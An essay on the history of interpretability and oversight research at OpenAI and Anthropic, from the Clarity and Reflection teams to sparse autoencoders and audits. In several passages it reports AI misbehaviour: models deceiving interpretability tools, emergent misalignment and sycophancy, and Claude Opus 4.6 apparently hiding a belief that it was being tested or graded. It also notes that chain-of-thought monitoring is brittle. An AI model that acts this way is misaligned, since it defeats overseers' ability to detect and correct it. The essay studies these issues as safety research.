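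Olah stood apart because he had an unfinished line of work with its own collaborators and tools. A past at Google doesn't explain the division by itself, since Irving had also worked at Google Brain before going into oversight at OpenAI. His work at Google Brain was on theorem proving with neural networks, according to the podcast page of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Olah already knew people in oversight, as he and Christiano had both co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a widely read 2016 paper.

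Interpretability research also had its own journal, *Distill*. Olah credited any novelty in his views less to himself than to "a separate intellectual community loosely clustered around Distill". In *Distill: Supporting Clarity in Machine Learning*, Carter and Olah (2017) announced the journal from Google Brain on 20 March 2017, in collaboration with OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research. The team's name may come from that subtitle, though no source makes the connection. In a post the same day, *Distill* (2017), OpenAI promised to provide a member of the journal's steering committee and help with funding. OpenAI was therefore supporting this community about a year before it hired Olah.

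*Distill*'s founders believed that researchers got too little credit for explanations, visualizations and interactive articles because these did not look like real scientific publications. They intended the journal to publish such work with peer review and the other features of a normal journal, so that authors could count it towards an academic career. In an August 2018 update, Distill (2018) reported more than a million readers and an average of 23 citations per paper, but only 12 papers. Its circle was so small that editors often had social ties to the authors, so the journal regularly brought in outside editors to avoid conflicts of interest, including for the feature visualization and activation atlas articles.

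This community helps explain why Clarity's thinking developed separately from that of other safety researchers. Its members were united by an interest in clear explanation, and Olah warned that not all of them shared his views on safety. He described himself as probably "more motivated by aesthetics than optimism". Some of these people might have been reluctant to join a team whose purpose was alignment, although that is a guess. Still, *Distill* was open to oversight researchers. Irving and Askell published their paper there and thanked Carter and Schubert for extensive help with its structure, diagrams and formatting.

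### Researchers' choice, or a hedge

OpenAI may simply have let good researchers work on what they wanted. An employee who wrote about the company after Olah left thought that its leaders controlled staffing and resources but left particular research directions largely to researchers. If this was already true in 2018, Clarity may have existed because Olah wanted to do interpretability research and OpenAI wanted to employ him. But the employee's account is one person's opinion about a later period.

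In an essay on progress in machine intelligence, however, OpenAI wrote that from around 2017 it increasingly directed its research towards "a small number of very scalable directions". The slow, manual study of the curve detectors hardly fits that description. Perhaps leaders gave safety researchers more freedom than others, or perhaps the sentence mainly describes the effort to build more capable systems. The researchers'-choice explanation could still be right in either case, but the essay makes it less safe to assume that OpenAI funded whatever its staff found interesting.

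One could also see the two teams as a hedge in case one approach failed. None of the available sources attributes this reasoning to OpenAI, and it works only if either approach could succeed without the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each has an independent 30 per cent chance of working. The chance of achieving safety is then 51 per cent (1 − 0.7²) if one success is enough, but only 9 per cent (0.3²) if both are required. If both are required, running two teams is not a hedge, and somebody has to make sure that their results fit together. In his slides, Irving leans towards this view, at least for very capable systems.

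Of these explanations, the division by question has the best evidence, because an OpenAI researcher drew it on a chart at the time. Different skills and an existing group make it easy to see why the teams were divided where they were. The only support for the idea that the split was a hedge is that hedging would have been sensible under some assumptions.

### Where the two programmes needed each other

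Clarity could have helped Reflection with Christiano's biggest open problem, which was whether and how overseers could use what a model knows. Suppose a model translates from a language that its overseer can't read. The model may have learned that a certain phrase is an insult, but the overseer rewards whichever translation sounds natural. This feedback trains the model to sound natural, and the person who needs to know about the insult never finds out unless someone can read that knowledge from the model's activations.

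Irving made a similar point about debate. Researchers can train two debating systems to see each other's internal states, which he called thoughts, but the human judge doesn't see them. If one debater claims that the other is arguing in bad faith, the judge can only ask for evidence. Irving wanted the accuser to be able to win by pointing to the malicious thought itself. He thought this required "a hybrid of debate and interpretability". Interpretability would make a thought visible, and debate would select the few worth inspecting, since an advanced system would have far too many for a person to check. He added that the details were unclear.

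One difficulty is that such thoughts are statistical, because training averages over many examples. In Irving's example, InceptionV1 gave "pole dancing" a higher probability for a picture because it showed a woman, although she was obviously there to hit a punching bag. The inference may be valid across the training data and still be objectionable. To judge it, a person needs to know about many photographs, so a debate that can check only single facts is badly suited to the task.

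Irving showed the problem with the average height of everyone on Earth. If the judge can check only one person's height, the debaters have to keep dividing the world's population into smaller groups until they reach an individual. With seven billion people and two equal groups each time, that takes about 33 steps. His shortcut is to let a debater name an average a, pick one person at random, and subtract (a − h)² points, where h is that person's height. The expected loss is

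E[(a − h)²] = (a − m)² + Var(h)

where m is the true average and Var(h) measures how much heights vary. The debater can't change Var(h), so the best strategy is to answer m, the truth. A similar scheme might let a judge test a claim about a neuron on randomly chosen photographs, but Irving presented these ideas as unfinished.

Hubinger thought interpretability could be a big "boon for informed oversight", meaning oversight by someone who knows enough about how a system reached its output to judge it properly. His overseer would be a person assisted by AI, as in Christiano's programme. Developers could then reward a model during training for being transparent to that overseer. As with any training on how a model reaches its outputs, the model might learn to deceive the interpretability tool.

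The two teams published little joint research. Carter and Schubert gave only editorial help with the debate paper. Christiano took part in its trial debates, but no member of Clarity is listed as an author. Staff may well have talked in private, since they belonged to the same small safety group, but neither team published an experiment in which interpretability tools helped a person oversee GPT-3.

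### What separation gained and cost

Clarity's independence gave it time for work such as the study of curve detectors, which would not have improved the API. Christiano, by contrast, counted it as an advantage that people deploying GPT-3 cared whether his team, Reflection, succeeded, and that the team handled everything from an "interesting idea" to a "production-ready system". A joint team with customers waiting would probably have dropped the curve detector work early, before it produced the best evidence that people can read an algorithm from a network's weights.

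The drawback was that Clarity had no comparable route into training and deployment. Christiano expected his team's successful ideas to move from concept to prototype to product, and he regarded this as practice for more powerful systems. Irving's slides described a two-stage plan for Clarity. The first stage was "For now, just look", and the later one was to train away bad thoughts or remove them by surgery. The later stage needed access to models in training, which was Reflection's area. The clearest published step towards it, the edited CoinRun agent, was an experiment on a video game.

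Interpretability findings can reach developers without a formal route. Olah's best candidate for a case in which this style of research had improved models was *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, an early *Distill* article about grid-like patterns in images that networks generate. He found it striking that the research helped less with benchmark scores than with getting models to do what people intended. But one example from before the team existed is weak support for relying on publication alone.

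Separation also made Clarity's reasoning harder for other safety researchers to follow. Ben Pace, who helped run the forum where Hubinger's essay appeared, admired the work but wrote in a comment that he didn't understand how the team expected advanced AI to go wrong, or what technical work it thought would prevent this. He asked for a clear account of how dangerous optimisation enters a system and why transparency would let people find and remove it. Nobody from Clarity replied. A team that regularly had to justify its plans to Christiano's group might have had an answer ready, though Pace conceded that his request was difficult.

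On 2 July 2021, Distill, the journal that supported this community, announced a one-year hiatus and warned that it might last indefinitely (Distill, 2021). Olah and Cammarata were among the four people who drafted the statement. The editors no longer believed that a journal helped unconventional articles gain recognition. They thought open-minded institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared, while conservative ones were not swayed by a journal's name. In their view, the main obstacle for authors was the work itself, which required an unusual mix of scientific and design skills.

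The editors were also exhausted. They were volunteers with other jobs, and had spent more than 50 hours helping with some early articles. After mentoring an author, they had to decide whether to reject the article. Critics complained that *Distill* published too many papers by its own editors, and the journal had held back several that the editors considered valuable. Topos Institute's *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025) attributes the closure largely to burnout and notes that the journal has had no successor. Olah had left OpenAI before the hiatus, so it could not have hurt the team he led there. But the hiatus shows the risk of a separate community in which the same few people write, edit and promote much of the work.

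Separate interpretability teams have nevertheless remained common. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes one at Anthropic, which treats understanding the inner workings of language models as a foundation for safety. OpenAI's later job advertisement, *Researcher, Interpretability*, places such a team within its Safety Systems division and describes a role that involves making powerful models safer. Companies evidently still find the specialisation useful. Merging Clarity with Reflection in 2020 would probably have done more harm than good, when the two were studying such different models. A smaller change, such as a shared project on GPT-3, could have tested whether interpretability helped overseers without ending the slow work on circuits.

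## What OpenAI lost and rebuilt after the move to Anthropic

Clarity and Reflection had little time left for a shared project. On 29 December, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving with "a handful" of colleagues. They were planning a new project that would probably focus less on product development and more on research. OpenAI did not name the colleagues or mention interpretability. Olah was one of them, and the project became Anthropic.

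In the same notice, OpenAI put Mira Murati, who had led the rollout of the API, in charge of research, products and partnerships. It wanted to bring research, products and safety closer together. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said its focus on research, especially safety, had never been stronger.

### Who left and who stayed

Judging by author lists, some of the Clarity team seem to have stayed at OpenAI when Olah left. Goh was still there in March 2021 and had led the work on interpreting CLIP (Kahn, 2021, *Researchers are peering inside computer brains. What they've found will surprise you*). Cammarata and Goh were authors of OpenAI's 2023 study of neurons in GPT-2, and Goh was also an author of its 2024 paper on sparse autoencoders. At least two of the six people who wrote *Zoom In* therefore took part in OpenAI's later interpretability work.

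Carter had moved to Anthropic by April 2024, when he and Olah were recruiting for their new team in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), though this doesn't show when he joined. There is too little evidence to say where Schubert and Petrov went.

OpenAI also seems to have lost interpretability researchers to Anthropic much later. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) lists Dan Mossing and Jeff Wu among its Anthropic co-authors. They are presumably the same Mossing named on two of OpenAI's interpretability posts from late 2025 and the same Wu named on its 2022 alignment plan.

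### Hilton's account and the objection to it

The most direct account from inside OpenAI comes from Jacob Hilton, first author of *Understanding RL Vision*, who still worked there in 2022. In *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, published that year, he confirmed that most interpretability research at the company had stopped after the split. Several members of Olah's former team remained, but most of them no longer worked on interpretability. Hilton's admission is fairly credible because it is hardly praise of OpenAI, which would be easier to distrust given that Altman and Murati had reviewed a draft of the post.

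Hilton's work had also changed direction. After studying the CoinRun agent, he led WebGPT, a project in which a language model answered questions by searching the web. He wanted to use the project to explore scalable oversight and truthfulness.

Hilton also disputed the belief that most of OpenAI's alignment researchers had left for Anthropic. Of the seven people on the Reflection team at the time of the split, four were still at OpenAI in 2022 and none was at Anthropic. He estimated that roughly 100 of the company's researchers worked on capabilities, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy. So OpenAI still had an alignment programme, but interpretability had nearly disappeared from it.

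One commenter accepted the figure for Reflection but thought it would mislead readers. As the commenter understood it, many people who cared about safety had worked in other roles, including engineering, and had disagreed strongly with OpenAI's leaders, mostly over safety. Amodei himself had led much of the capabilities research, and he took many researchers and engineers with him. Counting only one seven-person team would leave all of them out. The commenter admitted that this understanding might be wrong.

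Hilton then added a note to his post saying that the figure alone was not meant to give a complete picture of the split, which was more complicated than he was able to explain. He later regretted mentioning Anthropic at all, since he couldn't do the subject justice. Another commenter pointed out that some former employees had signed agreements not to criticise OpenAI, so the absence of a fuller public account proves little.

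The objection is good but concerns safety-minded staff in general, so it doesn't affect what Hilton wrote about interpretability. His figure for Reflection is now out of date, though. Wu and Daniel Ziegler, another co-author of Anthropic's 2026 paper, are both listed on the summarization paper that Hilton used to identify Reflection's members, so at least two of the seven seem to have joined Anthropic eventually.

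In *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), OpenAI acknowledged that it was "currently underinvested" in interpretability and robustness, and it asked researchers in both fields to apply. It listed this among the limitations of its plan, which was to train AI systems with human feedback, train them to help people evaluate other systems, and train them to do alignment research.

### The publication record

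OpenAI's main interpretability publications form two groups with a gap of about two years between them.

| Date | Work | Network studied |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Activation atlases, with Google | InceptionV1 |
| March 2020 to April 2021 | Circuits thread, nine articles by the team and collaborators | Mostly InceptionV1 |
| April 2020 | OpenAI Microscope | Eight or nine image networks |
| 2020 | *Understanding RL Vision* | An agent that plays CoinRun |
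| March 2021 | Study of multimodal neurons | CLIP |
| May 2023 | Neuron explanations written by GPT-4 | GPT-2 |
| June 2024 | Sparse autoencoder with 16 million features | GPT-4 |
| 2025 | Features linked to emergent misalignment | GPT-4o |
| November 2025 | Weight-sparse transformers | Small language models trained for the purpose |
| December 2025 | Tracing unwanted answers to features | Language models with known faults |
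| 2025 or 2026 | Features that suppress emergent misalignment | Fine-tuned language models |

The year 2018 has no entry because *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* came from Google. The team studied vision networks before the gap, and OpenAI studied language models after it.

The research slowed earlier than the publication dates suggest. The study of CLIP and some articles in the Circuits thread came out after Olah left, but the work behind them began earlier. Smaller pieces may also have been published during the gap.

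Counting publications is an even worse way to compare companies. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the website where its team publishes, has 20 entries from December 2021 to March 2024, while the table has one from OpenAI for the same period. But five of Anthropic's entries are collections of small updates, and others are exercises, videos or software, while OpenAI's nine Circuits articles take up a single row. A count also leaves out any pre-release inspection of a model that a company never publishes.

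### OpenAI's return to interpretability

When OpenAI resumed publishing, it tried to automate what Clarity had done by hand. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron in GPT-2 and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responded to. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations on other text from the explanation alone. The explanation's score depended on how closely the predictions followed the real activations.

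OpenAI produced explanations for all 307,200 neurons in the largest version of GPT-2. This was far faster than Clarity's work, which had taken months to cover ten neurons. Just over 1,000 of the explanations, about one in 300, scored 0.8 or higher. Scores may be low partly because many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which a short explanation can't capture. The explanations also describe only what neurons respond to, not how the network computes those responses.

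Two months later, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that aimed to work out within four years how to align AI systems much more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, who had joined from DeepMind in early 2021, soon after Olah left. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. Filan (2023) interviewed Leike about the plan in *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a podcast episode. Leike wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research and help make progress in interpretability. The plan also included an automated search for problems inside models and tests on models that researchers had deliberately misaligned, which resembles Clarity's auditing game on a larger scale.

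The 2024 paper replaced single neurons with autoencoder features. DeepScience's *Mechanistic interpretability 2026*, a secondary source, describes OpenAI's network as a k-sparse autoencoder. In this design the strengths of the features are

f = TopK(W(x − b))

where x is the list of activations, b a constant list and W a table of weights. TopK keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. If four features have strengths of 5, 0.4, 3 and 0.1 and k is 2, only the 5 and the 3 survive. Researchers can therefore choose directly how many features are active, without having to tune a penalty as Gorton did. The copy was far from perfect. OpenAI reported that when it replaced GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's version, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

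### Features behind bad behaviour

In 2025 OpenAI used such features to study emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on something narrow, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. It found a feature in GPT-4o's activations that it called a "misaligned persona". To find it, researchers compared the model before and after the harmful fine-tuning and selected the features whose activations had changed most. They then strengthened or weakened each one and had another model grade the answers. This kind of comparison is called model diffing, and Clarity had been working on it in 2019 without publishing a result.

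The method has two weaknesses, which Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, set out to fix. It requires a second, closely related model without the fault, and the features that change most needn't be the ones that cause the bad behaviour. They instead took a single model that sometimes answered a prompt well and sometimes badly, and estimated how much each feature contributed to the bad answer. For a feature with direction d, the estimate is

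δ = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the list of activations, ā is its average over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the loss, which is lower when the answer is more likely. As an invented example, if g · d is −0.2, a · d is 5 and ā · d is 1, then δ is 0.8, so returning the feature to its average level would raise the loss by about 0.8 and make the answer less likely. The researchers subtracted the same estimate for a good answer to the same prompt, then averaged the differences. The method is similar to the attribution formula in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, applied to features in a language model.

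The researchers tried this on a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs of good and bad answers, and on one that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have, using 148 pairs. In both cases, the 100 features with the highest estimates included more that could change the behaviour than the 100 that differed most between models. The same feature ranked first both times. Strengthening it in a model without the fault increased misalignment by 53 per cent and undesirable agreement by 40 per cent. The feature responded to heated political writing, and they called it the "provocative" feature.

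These experiments are useful because they change the model and measure the effect. But GPT-5 graded the answers, and a feature that can produce a behaviour when strongly amplified may contribute less to it in normal use. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* suggests that emergent misalignment also involves the weakening of other features. Restoring some of these made misaligned models behave better, although suppressing them in the original model often did little to make it misbehave.

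### Training a model to be readable

Clarity always tried to untangle networks that had already been trained. In November 2025, OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* described training a network to be less tangled from the start. Leo Gao and his colleagues trained models similar to GPT-2 but forced most of the weights to be zero, so each neuron connects to a few dozen others instead of thousands.

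The researchers chose simple tasks and cut the model down to the smallest circuit that could still do each one. According to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), these circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with a similar loss. In one task, the model had to close a Python string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. Two neurons in an early layer detected the quotation mark and classified it as single or double, and a later attention head copied the type to the end of the string. By deleting parts of the model, the researchers showed that this circuit was both necessary and sufficient for the task.

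This comes closer to Goh's standard of a readable replacement than the hand-made curve detectors did, though only for tasks the researchers had chosen for their simplicity. Large parts of these models remained unexplained. The models were also much smaller than OpenAI's leading systems and inefficient to train, so the team experimented with "bridges" that translate between the activations of a sparse model and those of an existing ordinary one.

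Outside researchers have started to examine the claim. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends it, as its title suggests, to single weights. But it also cites a critique that such circuits may be "interpretable yet unfaithful", meaning that a small circuit may get the right answer in a different way from the whole model.

### Anthropic's programme

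Olah's new team turned to language models immediately. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls that the founders made interpretability central to the company and spent 2021 developing the mathematics and software for it. With *Distill* on hiatus, the team published on its own website. Its first paper, in December 2021, presented a mathematical framework for reverse-engineering small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models.

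In March 2022 the team published a paper on induction heads, which continue patterns that have already appeared in a text. If "Anna Kowalski" occurs early in a story, such a head helps the model predict "Kowalski" when "Anna" appears again. But most single neurons responded to a jumble of words and concepts. In September 2022 the team studied superposition in small artificial models, and in October 2023 it used a sparse autoencoder to extract readable features from a one-layer transformer.

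By May 2024 Anthropic's team had trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. OpenAI's paper applying the method to GPT-4 followed in June, so the two companies were close on this method despite OpenAI's pause. Anthropic had the larger team, with 17 people working on interpretability in April 2024, ten of them hired in 2023. It estimated that the whole field had perhaps 50 full-time positions.

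Anthropic was also setting up a working group to design models that are easier to understand, whose members would belong to both the interpretability team and the team that trains new models. In an earlier attempt in 2022, the interpretability team found that a different activation function made more neurons understandable, but Olah later concluded that this was the wrong approach.

In 2025 Anthropic moved from listing features to tracing the connections between them. Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with a feature for "capital" to activate "Austin". The same research found that a model writing a rhyming couplet represented the word "rabbit" before it started the second line.

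Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later tried to skip lists of features altogether. They train one copy of a model, AV, to turn a list of activations h into a paragraph of text z, and another copy, AR, to recover h from the text. Training minimises the average of

‖h − AR(z)‖²

over many activations. The recovered activations accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the originals.

In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The generated paragraphs suggested that the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in other languages. The paragraphs also contain false statements, for instance that a text mentions a particular king when it only mentions his dynasty. The researchers therefore look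 for recurring themes and check them by other methods.

They also changed a rabbit to a mouse in a paragraph about the rhyming couplet, converted the edit back into activations and added these to the model. The rhyme changed as intended only about half the time. This is reasonable evidence that the text reflects something the model uses, but such edits control the rhyme only crudely.

Another 2026 Anthropic paper reports a "global workspace" in language models, a term borrowed from a theory of how the brain makes information widely available. The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that others reproduced the paper's main findings on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. The paper acknowledges that well-practised bad behaviour might bypass the workspace. A tool that reads only the workspace would then miss it.

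### What each company could look for

In March 2021 OpenAI could find some of CLIP's stereotypes by inspecting its neurons. Kahn reported that one neuron responded to both the Middle East and terrorism, and another to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. Sutskever told him that networks might have weaknesses that testing doesn't reveal, but thought developers could correct such associations with a fairly small number of extra training examples.

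OpenAI published no comparable inspection of the language models it was selling by 2022. Its alignment plan lists several faults in InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback. The model sometimes failed to follow simple instructions, made false statements, carried out harmful tasks and gave biased or toxic answers. People can find all of these faults by reading the output, but they would learn much less that way about a fault that had not yet affected any answer they read.

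Reasoning models later gave OpenAI another source of evidence. Before answering, these models write out their reasoning in a chain of thought, which a person or a second model can read. In *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, OpenAI reports that this text currently seems informative about behaviour such as deception, and that it has been more immediately useful than reverse-engineering. OpenAI also calls relying fully on the text "a brittle strategy", because it may not stay informative. The method doesn't work on models that don't write out their reasoning.

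Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found this kind of gap during Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The generated paragraphs suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't write this down. Nobody can check such a belief directly, so the researchers tested whether the signal changed as expected. It appeared more often in tests than in ordinary use, and less often when they made the tests more realistic. Anthropic also used the method in its audit of Claude Mythos Preview, where it revealed unwritten reasoning about how the model's work would be graded.

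| Fault | Evidence inside the model | Evidence in behaviour or writing |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes in CLIP | Neurons that respond to a group of people and something offensive | Wrong or offensive labels |
| False or toxic answers from InstructGPT | None published in OpenAI's 2022 plan | Human ratings of answers |
| Emergent misalignment | Features that raise or lower it | Graded answers, which Dupre la Tour and Mossing needed to start their search |
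| Unstated belief that a test is under way | Anthropic's generated paragraphs, in Claude Opus 4.6 | Missing from the written reasoning |

By 2025 OpenAI could often investigate a fault inside a model once somebody had noticed it, but Anthropic had gone further towards searching models for faults that nobody suspected. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team planted a fault and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. In a later exercise, AI agents equipped with the generated paragraphs could find the source of a planted fault without seeing the training data that caused it.

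Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model might contain a billion concepts. If Sonnet contained a billion, those features would cover about 3 per cent of them. He wanted interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and he urged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to put more resources into the field. He heads a competitor that hoped to profit from interpretability, so he isn't a neutral judge of their efforts. In September 2026 Axios described the usual way of testing a model as giving it a task and watching what it does.

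### How much the departure explains

The departure is the best explanation for the pause in 2021 and 2022. The timing fits, and Hilton connected the two directly. Several of the people who knew how to do the work stayed, so a shortage of trained staff can't be the whole reason. Hilton also thought that OpenAI's leaders would have welcomed talented people who wanted to lead new alignment work. If researchers largely chose their own directions, as he believed, the interpretability programme could have lapsed because its leader had left, without anyone cancelling it.

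The turn to language models would probably have delayed OpenAI's interpretability research in 2021 even without the departures. That year Olah put the largest circuit that researchers had carefully understood at 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. Clarity's best methods also depended on images. Even Anthropic, with Olah and a strong commitment to interpretability, needed about a year to publish its first paper on transformers. But Anthropic had published several substantial papers by the end of 2022, while OpenAI's next main work came in May 2023.

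The API business gave OpenAI a reason to prefer human feedback over interpretability. People preferred the answers of InstructGPT, which was trained with human feedback, to those of an ordinary model 100 times larger. The extra training took less than 2 per cent of the computing power used to train GPT-3, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback. Interpretability had no result that customers would notice as quickly. Commercial pressure can't fully explain OpenAI's preference, since Anthropic also sells language models and kept its interpretability team. But commercial pressure may have determined what the remaining Clarity members did after Olah left.

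The end of Superalignment came too late to explain the pause. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* dates the end to May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike had left. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI still published its work on GPT-4's features the following month and several more studies in 2025, so losing leaders a second time did not stop its interpretability research as the first loss had. The second loss may still have left the programme smaller than it would have been with a large share of OpenAI's computing power.

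OpenAI now has a team called Interpretability. In the team's undated job advertisement, OpenAI asks for research that leads to "demonstrable usefulness and/or long-term scalability". In 2026 the company merged its safety and research teams under one leader. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, argued that this would give safety work an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models. Critics said that a safety team inside research has less power to delay a product. The merger may give the interpretability team the access to models in training that Clarity lacked, but it may also leave less room for slow work with no immediate use.
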